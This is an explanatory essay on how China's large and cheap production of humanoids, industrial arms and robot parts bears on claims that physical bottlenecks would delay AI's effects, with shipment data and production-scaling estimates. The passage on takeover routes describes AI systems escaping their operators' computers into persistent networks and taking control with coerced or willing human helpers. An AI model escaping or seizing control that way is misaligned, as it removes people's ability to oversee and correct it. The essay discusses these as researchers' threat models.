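# What China's Robot Manufacturing Scale Means for the Physical Limits on AI

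## What is AI's physical-world bottleneck?

The physical-world bottleneck is the claim that shortages of robots, human labour, factories and materials would limit what advanced AI can do outside computers. People usually raise it against forecasts that AI will transform the economy or escape human control within a few years of matching human thinking. New software can reach every country in an afternoon, but a steel mill takes longer because people or machines have to build it.

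China matters here because it makes more robots and robot parts than any other country, at falling prices. If the bottleneck is a shortage of robots, that output ought to weaken the objection. How much it does so depends on exactly what is scarce, which people who raise the objection often leave vague. The answer matters for the wider debate about AI. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation organisation METR, agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group, that much of the disagreement in that debate comes down to how far people expect AI to speed up science, infrastructure and manufacturing.

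### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do remotely, at a competitive cost. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses much the same idea. OpenAI's definition, which Cotra quotes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, requires systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and economically valuable work includes physical jobs such as plumbing. The restriction to remote work matters because if AGI had to include plumbing, the bottleneck would disappear by definition, since nothing would count as AGI until capable robots existed.

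An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it roughly as years of advances arriving in months or less. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical output driven by automated factories and robots that build more of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, stress that this output means goods, buildings and infrastructure, and that GDP or stock prices could behave quite differently. Growth is usually measured by doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as yearly robot output, or the number of robots in use, takes to double. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade.

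An AI takeover is AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, sorts robots into five forms. An industrial arm is a programmable jointed machine, usually fixed in place, that welds, lifts or positions parts, mostly in car and electronics plants. A humanoid has a roughly human shape so that it can work in places meant for people and use their tools. A quadruped walks on four legs and does inspection, security and surveillance work. A wheeled robot drives itself across a floor or along a pavement, and most of those on sale are vacuum cleaners. A drone flies without a pilot on board.

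### The argument

Set out in steps, the bottleneck argument runs like this:

1. AI may come to do most cognitive work quickly, because developers can improve software fast and run many copies of it at once.
2. Economic growth, and power over other people, need physical work as well as thinking.
3. Robots able to do that physical work are few, and building many more of them is slow.
4. So the physical world would change years later than AI itself does.

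People who doubt fast change in the physical world often accept that AI could speed up AI research, and the evidence for this has grown. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low-single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues add that some tentative extrapolations have AI carrying out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also list possible obstacles: diminishing returns to research, experiments that use a lot of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more.

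Even this first step depends partly on the physical world. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips. Training new software takes about three months, while building new chip factories takes years. The paper gives only about even odds that better software alone could sustain an acceleration, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. If it can't, better chip design would have to help, and if that also falls short, the intelligence explosion would have to wait for new chip factories to be built.

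The second step rests on MacAskill and Moorhouse's observation that machines have so far complemented human labour, so adding more and more machines for the same number of people eventually leaves the people limiting output. AI would run into a version of the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a world in which everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every tiny decision. Another adviser would add almost nothing, an extra AI chip would earn less than it costs, and the intelligence explosion would fizzle out for lack of physical labour.

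*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formalises the bottleneck argument in an economic model where output depends on how much of each task gets done. A task is "bottleneck work" if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of that task done or its marginal product (the extra output from doing a little more of it) also grows without limit. The model assumes, without showing, that at least one physical task is bottleneck work, and its results depend on this assumption. With unlimited computing power, human labour keeps a lasting role if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate; with limited computing power, a large but finite cost can be enough. The everyday bottleneck argument requires less than either condition because it is only about delay, so a cost that takes ten years to bring down would be enough.

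On the third step, Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Arms, drones and wheeled robots are far more common, but a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can't do construction work. Developers can deploy software almost at once, but each additional robot needs components, a factory and (for now) human workers to assemble it.

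Much of the disagreement is over the word "years" in the conclusion. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and a stock of 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robot is a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. Lee saw it working well six years earlier and thought such robots would soon be everywhere, but they aren't. He knows of no hardware breakthrough that is missing, and suspects that reliability, maintenance costs and thin margins have held them back.

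The lunch robot shows that a machine that works can still spread slowly. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could do a welder's job for a fraction of the wage, because far more money would be at stake. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Both of them accept that there would be a lag, but the difference between two years and twenty matters a great deal to a government trying to prepare or an AI company deciding what to build.

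### Why physical work should come later

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, gives the most explicit reasons for the lag. It makes one claim about when physical automation starts and another about how fast it then goes.

It starts later, they argue, because cognitive tasks are easier to automate, especially in AI research. Cognitive tasks vary less than physical ones and leave plenty of data in documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. They are also done entirely on computers, which avoids the complications of working in the physical world.

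The first reason it then runs more slowly is that the underlying technology improves more slowly. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles every one to four years. At the fast end of that range, robotics would improve faster than chips. But gains in chips and algorithms multiply each other, so together they imply a doubling about every eight months, which is still faster than the most optimistic figure for robots.

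The other reason for a slower pace is how long each round of the feedback loop takes. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies immediately, but a company with a perfect humanoid would need years to make millions of them, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. This reason seems the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how fast robotics will progress. It is also the one that manufacturing capacity could change, since a country that already has large robot factories wouldn't have to build them first.

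Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical side to develop in three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people do physical work under detailed instruction from AI systems. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them. This requires better AI but no robots, so physical output could rise a good deal while robots were still scarce, which weakens the bottleneck argument. Lee grants that an AI could in principle run a whole society this way, with people in earpieces following orders, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Output in this stage would still be limited, because people can only work so efficiently and can't be manufactured as robots can.

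In the next stage, autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar describe a set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and that can reproduce themselves only as a group. The last stage, nanotechnology, is by far the most speculative of the three. In it, very small machines build a very wide range of structures. China's robot industry matters mainly for the transition from AI-directed human labor to autonomous factories, because that transition requires a supply of machines.

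### Bodies, control and everything else

The complaint that capable robots are scarce runs together three separate limits.

One physical bottleneck for AI is the supply of robot bodies, including the factories that assemble them and parts such as motors and reducers. Reducers are precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint.

Another bottleneck is the AI that controls robots. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a fixed script or a remote human operator. They think the main obstacle to wider use is poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. For instance, the company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot opening a lockbox and a door with a key, but has not shown it opening any other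 lock. Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are of so little use today because of their AI rather than their hardware. Binder goes further and denies that hardware is the bottleneck. Lee is less sure, mostly because of robots' hands.

The third limit is the rest of the industrial economy, which has to provide energy, chips, materials and construction. Even a robot that can do any job needs electricity and a chip. Binder, who is as confident as anyone about an industrial explosion, still expects shortages of machine tools and a slow expansion of electricity supply to hold back the early build-out for several years. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on growth after AGI, had long suspected that advanced chips would be the main constraint, but decided that they probably wouldn't prevent a fairly fast expansion. The industrial economy also depends on know-how. Lee thinks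 that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

Manufacturing scale directly affects only the first of these limits. A larger robot industry makes more bodies, more cheaply, but it doesn't supply the software to route a cable inside a cramped computer case or add power stations to the grid. It could help with these indirectly. Denain and Rivière point out that capable humanoids could help build factories and generate training data for better control, but this presupposes robots that are already capable. A country that makes many robots may also be good at building everything else. Davidson and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion that needed more chip factories as well as better software would be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states heavily,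 because of their industrial base and looser regulation. But their point is about industry in general, and a country could have the power stations and building firms without leading in robots.

It is unclear how plentiful robots would affect the other two limits. Cheap robots might lead to better control software and more power generation, because owners would want to put them to work. Or the robots might sit idle until the software arrived and then all become useful at once, which people in the field call a hardware overhang.

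### Two conclusions, two amounts of robot labour

People use the bottleneck argument to reach two conclusions, that industry can't expand very fast and that AI can't take over very soon. One could be wrong even if the other is right.

Rapid industrial expansion needs an enormous amount of robot labour. Billions of people do physical work today, so an economy can only outgrow its human workforce by adding machines on a comparable scale, along with the mines and power stations to support them. Even a few hundred thousand good humanoid robots would barely increase world output.

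No such figure exists for AI takeover, because it would depend on the route. Davidson and Hadshar observe that many routes involve AI control of new physical infrastructure, and those would come sooner if robots multiplied sooner. Other routes need little hardware. Chan and colleagues worry that AI systems could escape their operators' computers and form persistent networks that are hard to contain, which would not require robots. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They would have to become self-sufficient first only if they meant to kill everyone, because they would then have to maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Otherwise, the important question is how many people they would still need. Cotra guesses tens of millions today. If robots and automation reduced that number to a few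 thousand, she argues, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough, and that could happen with a robot fleet much too small to transform the world economy.

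## How many robots and robot parts does China make today?

Chinese companies make about 95% of the world's humanoid robots. They make a much smaller share of its industrial robots, even though factories in China install more than half of the new ones. This gap matters because a country that wants a very large robot fleet quickly has to be able to make robots as well as buy them.

The output and growth figures in the table are Denain and Rivière's estimates, with growth given as the doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend.

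| Robot type | World output, 2025 | Doubling time | China's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months | Chinese firms shipped 95% in the first half of 2026 | average just under $30,000 |
| Quadruped | about 81,000 | 10 months | one Chinese firm, Unitree, has about 40% | from about $1,600 |
| Industrial arm | about 570,000 | 8 years | 59% installed in China in 2025; Chinese firms' home sales were about a third of the world total | varies widely; materials cost less than half as much in China as in the US |
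| Wheeled robot | about 33 million | 3.5 years | no firm total; several of the largest vacuum-cleaner brands are Chinese | mostly hundreds of dollars |
| Drone | about 16 million | 2.7 years | no firm total; DJI, the largest consumer brand, is Chinese | from toys to costly industrial models |

Drones and wheeled robots made up about 99% of the robots built in 2025, so figures for how many "robots" a country makes mostly count drones and vacuum cleaners, unless they are for a specific type. Arms and humanoids matter most for the physical-world bottleneck because they pick things up and work on them.

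### Humanoids in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots the world makes, but two market-research firms have counted shipments for the first half of 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000, according to *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026).

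Other counts are further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) gives the highest figure, from another Chinese industry group that claims Chinese shipments passed 40,000. That is more than twice the lowest worldwide count. Counts for single companies differ too. Counterpoint puts Unitree's humanoid shipments for the half-year at over 7,000, while IDC puts them at roughly 5,000.

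The high counts may overstate the total. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that robot start-ups may inflate their sales to look commercially successful and that buyers may exaggerate their purchases to collect subsidies. The two highest counts also come from groups that represent the Chinese industry. But these groups may know of small makers that foreign analysts miss, and some counts may include machines with a human-like torso on a wheeled base. The safest estimate for the half-year seems to be between 19,000 and 25,000 robots.

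China's share is much less in doubt than the total. IDC puts it at 95%, and the Chinese group behind the 40,000 figure puts it at 97%. Counterpoint's top five makers are all Chinese and together account for 86% of shipments, so on its count China's share is at least that high. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives a lower share and cites IDC for the 19,000 robots it says China "shipped". That share probably measures purchases instead, because Koetsier, describing the same data, reports that Chinese customers bought about 78% of the robots.

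If both of IDC's percentages are right, Chinese makers sold at least 17% of the world's humanoids to buyers abroad, or about 4,000 robots in six months. This is useful evidence because Grant-Chapman and colleagues consider sales outside China, where Chinese firms have fewer home advantages, the true test of these companies.

Shipments kept rising after June. *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months of 2026 to more than 38,000. In August, Counterpoint had forecast that the full year would pass 50,000. That would be about three times the 2025 figure and imply a doubling time of around seven months, close to the earlier trend.

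Humanoid production is still tiny by industrial standards. Manufacturers shipped roughly 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026, or about one for every ninety industrial robots in the world's factories.

### Industrial robots: installed in China, made by Chinese firms

Industrial robots already do a large amount of physical work. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe the Chang'An car plant in Chongqing, where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles make a car every minute at 20% lower cost than traditional methods.

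The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. China installed 295,000 of them in 2024, 54% of the world total, and had 2,027,000 in use, according to IFR (2025). In 2025 it installed 354,000, up 20%, and its share of world installations rose to 59%, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States came second with almost 38,500, about one-ninth of China's total.

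All of these figures count robots by where they are installed. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 robots installed in China, or 55%, which is about a third of all the industrial robots installed in the world in 2025. Their share of world production is somewhat higher, since they also export, but it is far below China's 59% share of installations. Supplying 55% of the home market is still a big change from a decade ago, when imports met nearly three quarters of Chinese demand.

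The domestic share fell in 2025, from 57% the year before. Foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27% and Chinese suppliers' by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). One likely reason is that Chinese car plants, which mostly buy foreign arms, installed a record 78,900 robots, 38% more than in 2024. Grant-Chapman and colleagues put the Chinese suppliers' share at 31% in the car industry, compared with 59% in electronics, 80% in food and drink and reportedly 100% in textiles and clothing.

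Grant-Chapman and colleagues interpret this pattern as an early sign that Chinese firms may be better than their rivals at using innovation to enter new markets. That may be right, but market shares alone can't confirm it, because they would look the same if Chinese arms were cheap and good enough for packing food, while car makers still paid extra for the precision and long track record of Japanese and European ones.

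Grant-Chapman and colleagues say that China "produces" 57% of its industrial robots, but IFR's 57% is the share supplied by Chinese companies. Foreign firms also make robots in China, so the country must produce more robots than Chinese companies' sales suggest. This may partly explain why China's output of industrial robots grew by 28% in 2025 while Chinese suppliers' installations at home grew by only 15%. Exports and inflated reporting could also explain some of the gap.

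### Robots per worker

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world, with a density of 470 compared with 295 for the United States. Many reports repeated the comparison.

IFR's density figure was too high because it was based on far too few workers. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from IFR's numbers. If 1.76 million robots amount to 470 per 10,000 workers, China must have about 37 million manufacturing workers. China's statistical yearbook gives a similar figure, but it covers only "urban non-private units", a category left over from the command economy that excludes private companies. The 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Dividing the number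 of robots by the 105 million employees gives a density of 167 per 10,000.

IFR has since changed its method, and IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives China 166 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024. The blogger noted that this is close to 167, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the figures are a year apart and China added many robots in between. With 2,027,000 robots, a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers. That is almost exactly the census employees and the self-employed combined, so IFR seems to have adopted the broader count.

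IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives the newest figure for China's robot density, 193 for 2025. China ranks 19th in the world, behind the United States at 323 and South Korea at 1,066. If the number of workers hasn't changed, this density implies that China had about 2.35 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, nearly half of the world's 5 million.

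Robot density shows how automated the average factory is, and China's is lower than that of the United States. The total number of robots matters more for the physical-world bottleneck, because it reflects how many robots the country's engineers and repair shops already keep running. The low density means China's factories still have a lot of manual work for robots to take over, and IFR expects Chinese installations to keep growing by 5 to 10% a year until 2029 even without a breakthrough in AI.

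### What is inside a robot joint

Robot arms and the limbs of humanoids and quadrupeds are chains of powered joints. A few parts account for most of the cost and difficulty of making each joint.

Electric current in the motor's coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets and spins the shaft. Stronger magnets let a smaller, lighter motor do the same work, so robot makers want neodymium magnets, which are made with rare-earth metals.

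The reducer then trades the motor's speed for force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint 30 times a minute, with nearly a hundred times the turning force once friction has taken its share. Denain and Rivière describe three main types:

- In a planetary reducer, several small gears circle a central one and share the load. It suits joints that carry weight, such as the hips and thighs.
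- In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre disc rolls around inside a ring of pins. Many pins bear the force at once, so it stands up well to shocks. It is common in elbows.
- In a strain wave reducer, a thin, flexible ring of teeth sits inside a rigid ring that has two more teeth. An oval plug turns inside the flexible ring and presses it outwards, and each full turn shifts the ring by only two teeth. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth, the motor must turn 100 times for the joint to turn once. This makes the reducer compact enough for wrists and fingers.

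Some joints need a straight push instead of a rotation. A turning screw provides this by driving a nut along its thread. In the simplest version the nut slides on the thread, in a ball screw it rolls on small balls, and in a planetary roller screw it rolls on threaded rollers that can carry much heavier loads.

The last two parts are sensors. An encoder measures the angle of the shaft, so the controller can compare the joint's actual position with its target. A torque sensor measures how hard the joint is twisting, usually from the tiny deformation of a piece of metal, so the robot can detect when it has touched something. Cheaper robots often have no torque sensor and instead estimate the force from the motor's current.

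### Which parts China makes

China is strongest in robot parts that other industries also use. Grant-Chapman and colleagues call its supply chains for motors, sensors and batteries world-leading, and China also makes most of the world's neodymium magnets. Denain and Rivière estimate that each year factories worldwide make 7 billion cameras, 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors, and batteries with a total capacity of 2 billion kilowatt-hours.

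The reducer industry is much smaller. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 12 million strain wave reducers, 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers. Their reference design includes six planetary ones, so 50,000 humanoids would use about a tenth of the planetary reducers made worldwide each year.

Japanese companies have long led this market, notably Harmonic Drive Systems in strain wave reducers and Nabtesco in cycloidal ones. Chinese makers can now undercut them, partly because reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips. A reducer has to be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factory doesn't need a clean room.

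Japan and Europe are still important suppliers of planetary roller screws and of the most precise encoders and torque sensors. Little production data is public, so it is hard to tell how far Chinese firms have caught up. Denain and Rivière think even their own world totals for these parts are probably too low.

### Why Chinese robots are cheap

The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. The main reason is that robot makers share their suppliers with much larger industries. Chinese factories already make huge numbers of motors, power electronics, batteries and sensors for electric cars, and small, light motors with fast controllers for drones. They have therefore paid for the tooling and found most of the faults before a robot company places its first order.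 A start-up in a country without these industries would have to buy parts from far away or pay for small custom batches.

Car and electronics companies are also entering the robot business. The car maker BYD and the battery maker CATL have started robot projects, and the phone makers Huawei and Xiaomi are developing humanoids to help in their own factories. BYD, Huawei and Xiaomi cut their costs by making key components in-house, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect robot makers to do the same.

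Location also helps. Denain and Rivière point out that suppliers, assemblers and customers are in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters. An engineer who finds that a gearbox overheats can take it back to its maker and perhaps test a new version within days. A company that redesigns faster can get through more versions in a year and ends up with a cheaper and better product. Denain and Rivière think this lets Chinese reducer makers improve their products far faster than their more scattered Japanese competitors.

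Thousands of Chinese firms also compete on thin margins, and state support helps to keep them going, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. They cite a Reuters report of over $20 billion in government support for robotics in late 2024 and early 2025. The city of Guangzhou began paying a fifth of the price of locally made robots in 2014. State-affiliated companies also buy robots. China Mobile, a telecommunications company, bought $17 million worth of humanoids in 2025, enough for about 450 robots at that year's average price, or 3% of world output.

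Shared suppliers and short distances lower the cost of making a robot, while thin margins and subsidies only lower the price the customer pays. Sellers would have little reason to keep their margins thin if demand exceeded supply, so today's prices probably understate what buyers would pay early in a boom.

### Comparing like with like

Average prices also mislead when they cover different kinds of robots. IDC's average price for a humanoid fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Each robot may have become cheaper, or more buyers may have chosen small ones.

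Unitree's main product, the G1, costs about $13,500 in its basic version. It is roughly 1.3 metres tall, the height of a child, and sells mostly to researchers, teachers and hobbyist programmers. UBTech's Walker S, by contrast, is meant for car and electronics factories, so dividing the G1's price by a factory worker's yearly wage would greatly understate how long a factory robot takes to pay for itself. Some humanoids are cheaper than the G1, including a $3,555 model that Koetsier calls slow and basic.

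The same caution applies to quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière say Chinese makers have cut prices by over 90% relative to the American company Boston Dynamics. But a power company wouldn't use an entry-level $1,600 robot dog to inspect a substation in the rain.

### Shipments, orders and factory capacity

News reports mix three kinds of figures: robots shipped, robots ordered or promised, and robots a factory could make at full capacity. Only the shipment figures count robots that already exist.

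UBTech's shipments are well behind its target for 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the company raised its guidance for the year to 5,000 Walker S robots. Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTech shipped about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter. The third-quarter increase came partly from a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. To meet its guidance, UBTech would need to ship at least 800 Walker S robots in the fourth quarter, and probably far more, depending on how many of its earlier shipments were reception robots.

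Rated capacity can be even further from real output. RoboFab, a US factory owned by the robot maker Agility, has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes 150 to 500, at most a twentieth of the target.

In April 2026, press reports described a Chinese plant that was also rated at 10,000 humanoids a year. Only two companies were shipping at anything like that rate. Counterpoint puts shipments for the first half of the year at about 9,700 for Agibot and over 7,000 for Unitree, but only about 1,100 for Galbot, the third-largest maker. Unless the plant supplied one of the top two, it was probably running well below its rating before July. A rating that high is no longer implausible, though, because UBTech's third-quarter shipments would come to nearly 13,000 if sustained for a year.

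## How fast could robot production rise if demand surged?

If robots could do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than factories could make. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand surged like this at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. Output in 2026 will likely be just over 50,000.

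The estimate assumes that money is no constraint and that human managers, engineers and workers do everything. It leaves out robots building robots and factories run by AI, which could speed up production later. Denain and Rivière look at how quickly other industries grew when orders suddenly jumped, and then at which factories and parts would run short.

### Past demand shocks

The table gives their six main cases. Growth of 2.8x means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column divides growth after the shock by growth before it.

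| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

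Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up yearly growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out the highest row, synthetic rubber, and the lowest, FPV drones (small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera). Synthetic rubber was almost a new industry, so its growth started from a very small base, and it still took four years to build with huge government funding. The low figure for FPV drones is hard to reconcile with Denain and Rivière's own account of the industry, in which output grew from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The figure may cover a broader category of drone.

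Denain and Rivière apply the range to robots by multiplying each type's current annual growth by the acceleration. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, so it grows 2.3x a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2x to 5.1x a year, so output would double every 5 to 7 months, which they round to 5 to 8. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they give 10 to 16 months. Arms could be slower, because their output grows by only about 9% a year today. By the same arithmetic, it would take nearly 20 months to double with the 1.4x acceleration.

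Humanoid output is harder to project because nobody knows its normal growth rate. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach 16 million a year in 2030 without any demand shock. Denain and Rivière don't trust a trend that began with a few hundred robots, so they assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. This fits well with Counterpoint's shipment count for the third quarter of 2026, which amounts to about 64,000 a year and would grow to roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027 at a nine-month doubling time. Three years of accelerated growth from 200,000 would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

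The wartime record probably doesn't support that range. A nine-month doubling time already means output grows 2.5x a year, and the acceleration would raise that to between 3.5x and 5.5x. Only US tanks and synthetic rubber grew faster than 3.5x, and nothing in the table reached 5.5x. An industry that already more than doubles every year has less room to speed up than one that is barely growing. If humanoid output grew at the actual wartime rates instead, it would rise from 200,000 a year to 1.4 million after three years at the Soviet tank rate, 4.4 million at the fighter-plane rate and 18 million at the US tank rate.

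It isn't clear whether war is a good comparison. Governments at war can order a car company to make tanks, but a robot company can't compel its suppliers in the same way. The market for a machine that replaces manual labour would, however, be much larger than the market for shells, so manufacturers would have more money to spend on removing each obstacle. The result may also be too optimistic, because Denain and Rivière looked for shocks that forced a rapid increase in production and so are unlikely to have included industries that received a surge of orders and failed to respond.

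### Building the factories

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic when demand is huge and cost is not a constraint. Their main example is Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. A comparable plant takes two years or more in most Western countries.

Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant from petrol to electric cars, for instance, took 8 to 10 months. Chinese companies would gain less from conversion, since they can build a new plant about as quickly.

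Denain and Rivière estimate the number of plants needed from floor space. Agility's RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet, and they assume it will make 6,000 humanoids a year, 60% of its target, or about 0.09 per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot. At RoboFab's density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

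The assumed production density is the weak point in this calculation. At RoboFab's current output, the same 10 million humanoids would need 12 to 40 times as much floor space. The similarity to car plants makes the higher density believable, but RoboFab has not reached it yet.

Labour is a smaller worry. Denain and Rivière estimate that 20 plants would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run, and that companies could train most of the staff during construction. If larger factories were no more efficient than RoboFab, which plans to have 500 staff, the plants would need nearly 800,000 people, which is still less than 1% of China's manufacturing workforce.

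Extra shifts and faster lines could raise output several times over in the first year, from a low base, although Denain and Rivière argue that output can't rise much above its current trend until the new factories open. Vesti.bg's *Ерата на машините* describes a new UBTech factory that makes a humanoid every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of just over 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of single shifts. Running day and night, the line could in principle make about 50,000 a year if enough parts arrived. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says that Chinese production has got ahead of proven demand, so other makers there probably have idle capacity too. The American robot maker Figure claims to have gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, although it had delivered only about 350 of that model.

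### Tesla's conversion of a car plant

Tesla is testing how quickly a company can turn a car plant into a humanoid factory. In January 2026 it announced that it would stop making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, and use the space to make a million Optimus humanoids a year (MarketBeat, 2026). The last cars came off the line in May, and workers cleared the old equipment in 46 days, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). Tesla's July update still listed the robot line as under construction. By 21 October the company had made its first production-quality robots, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026).

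The first robots thus came about five months after the last cars, slightly faster than Denain and Rivière's range for conversions. Tesla has installed most of the line, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, expects to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Even if he is right, Tesla would reach that rate, a million robots a year, at least 17 months after the last car.

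The delay comes mainly from the robot and its parts. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. Musk says on an earnings call (transcript on AllMind) that an electric-car maker can buy wheels, mirrors and glass from existing suppliers, but Optimus has no supply chain, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. The hands are still the hardest part of the design, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) also mentions limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China.

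If other plants took as long as Tesla's to ramp up, factories started after a demand shock at the end of 2027 would open in the second half of 2028 and reach full output in late 2029 or 2030. Later plants should be quicker, because engineers would already have settled the design and found suppliers. But Tesla's dates are only targets, and the company has an interest in impressing investors.

### Running out of gearboxes

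Factories also need parts. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each major component by the number that one humanoid needs. This gives the most humanoids that today's suppliers could support each year if they sold only to humanoid makers. The last column shows how much each industry would have to grow to supply 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's output | Growth needed for 10 million |
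|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 10x |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 8x |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 8x |
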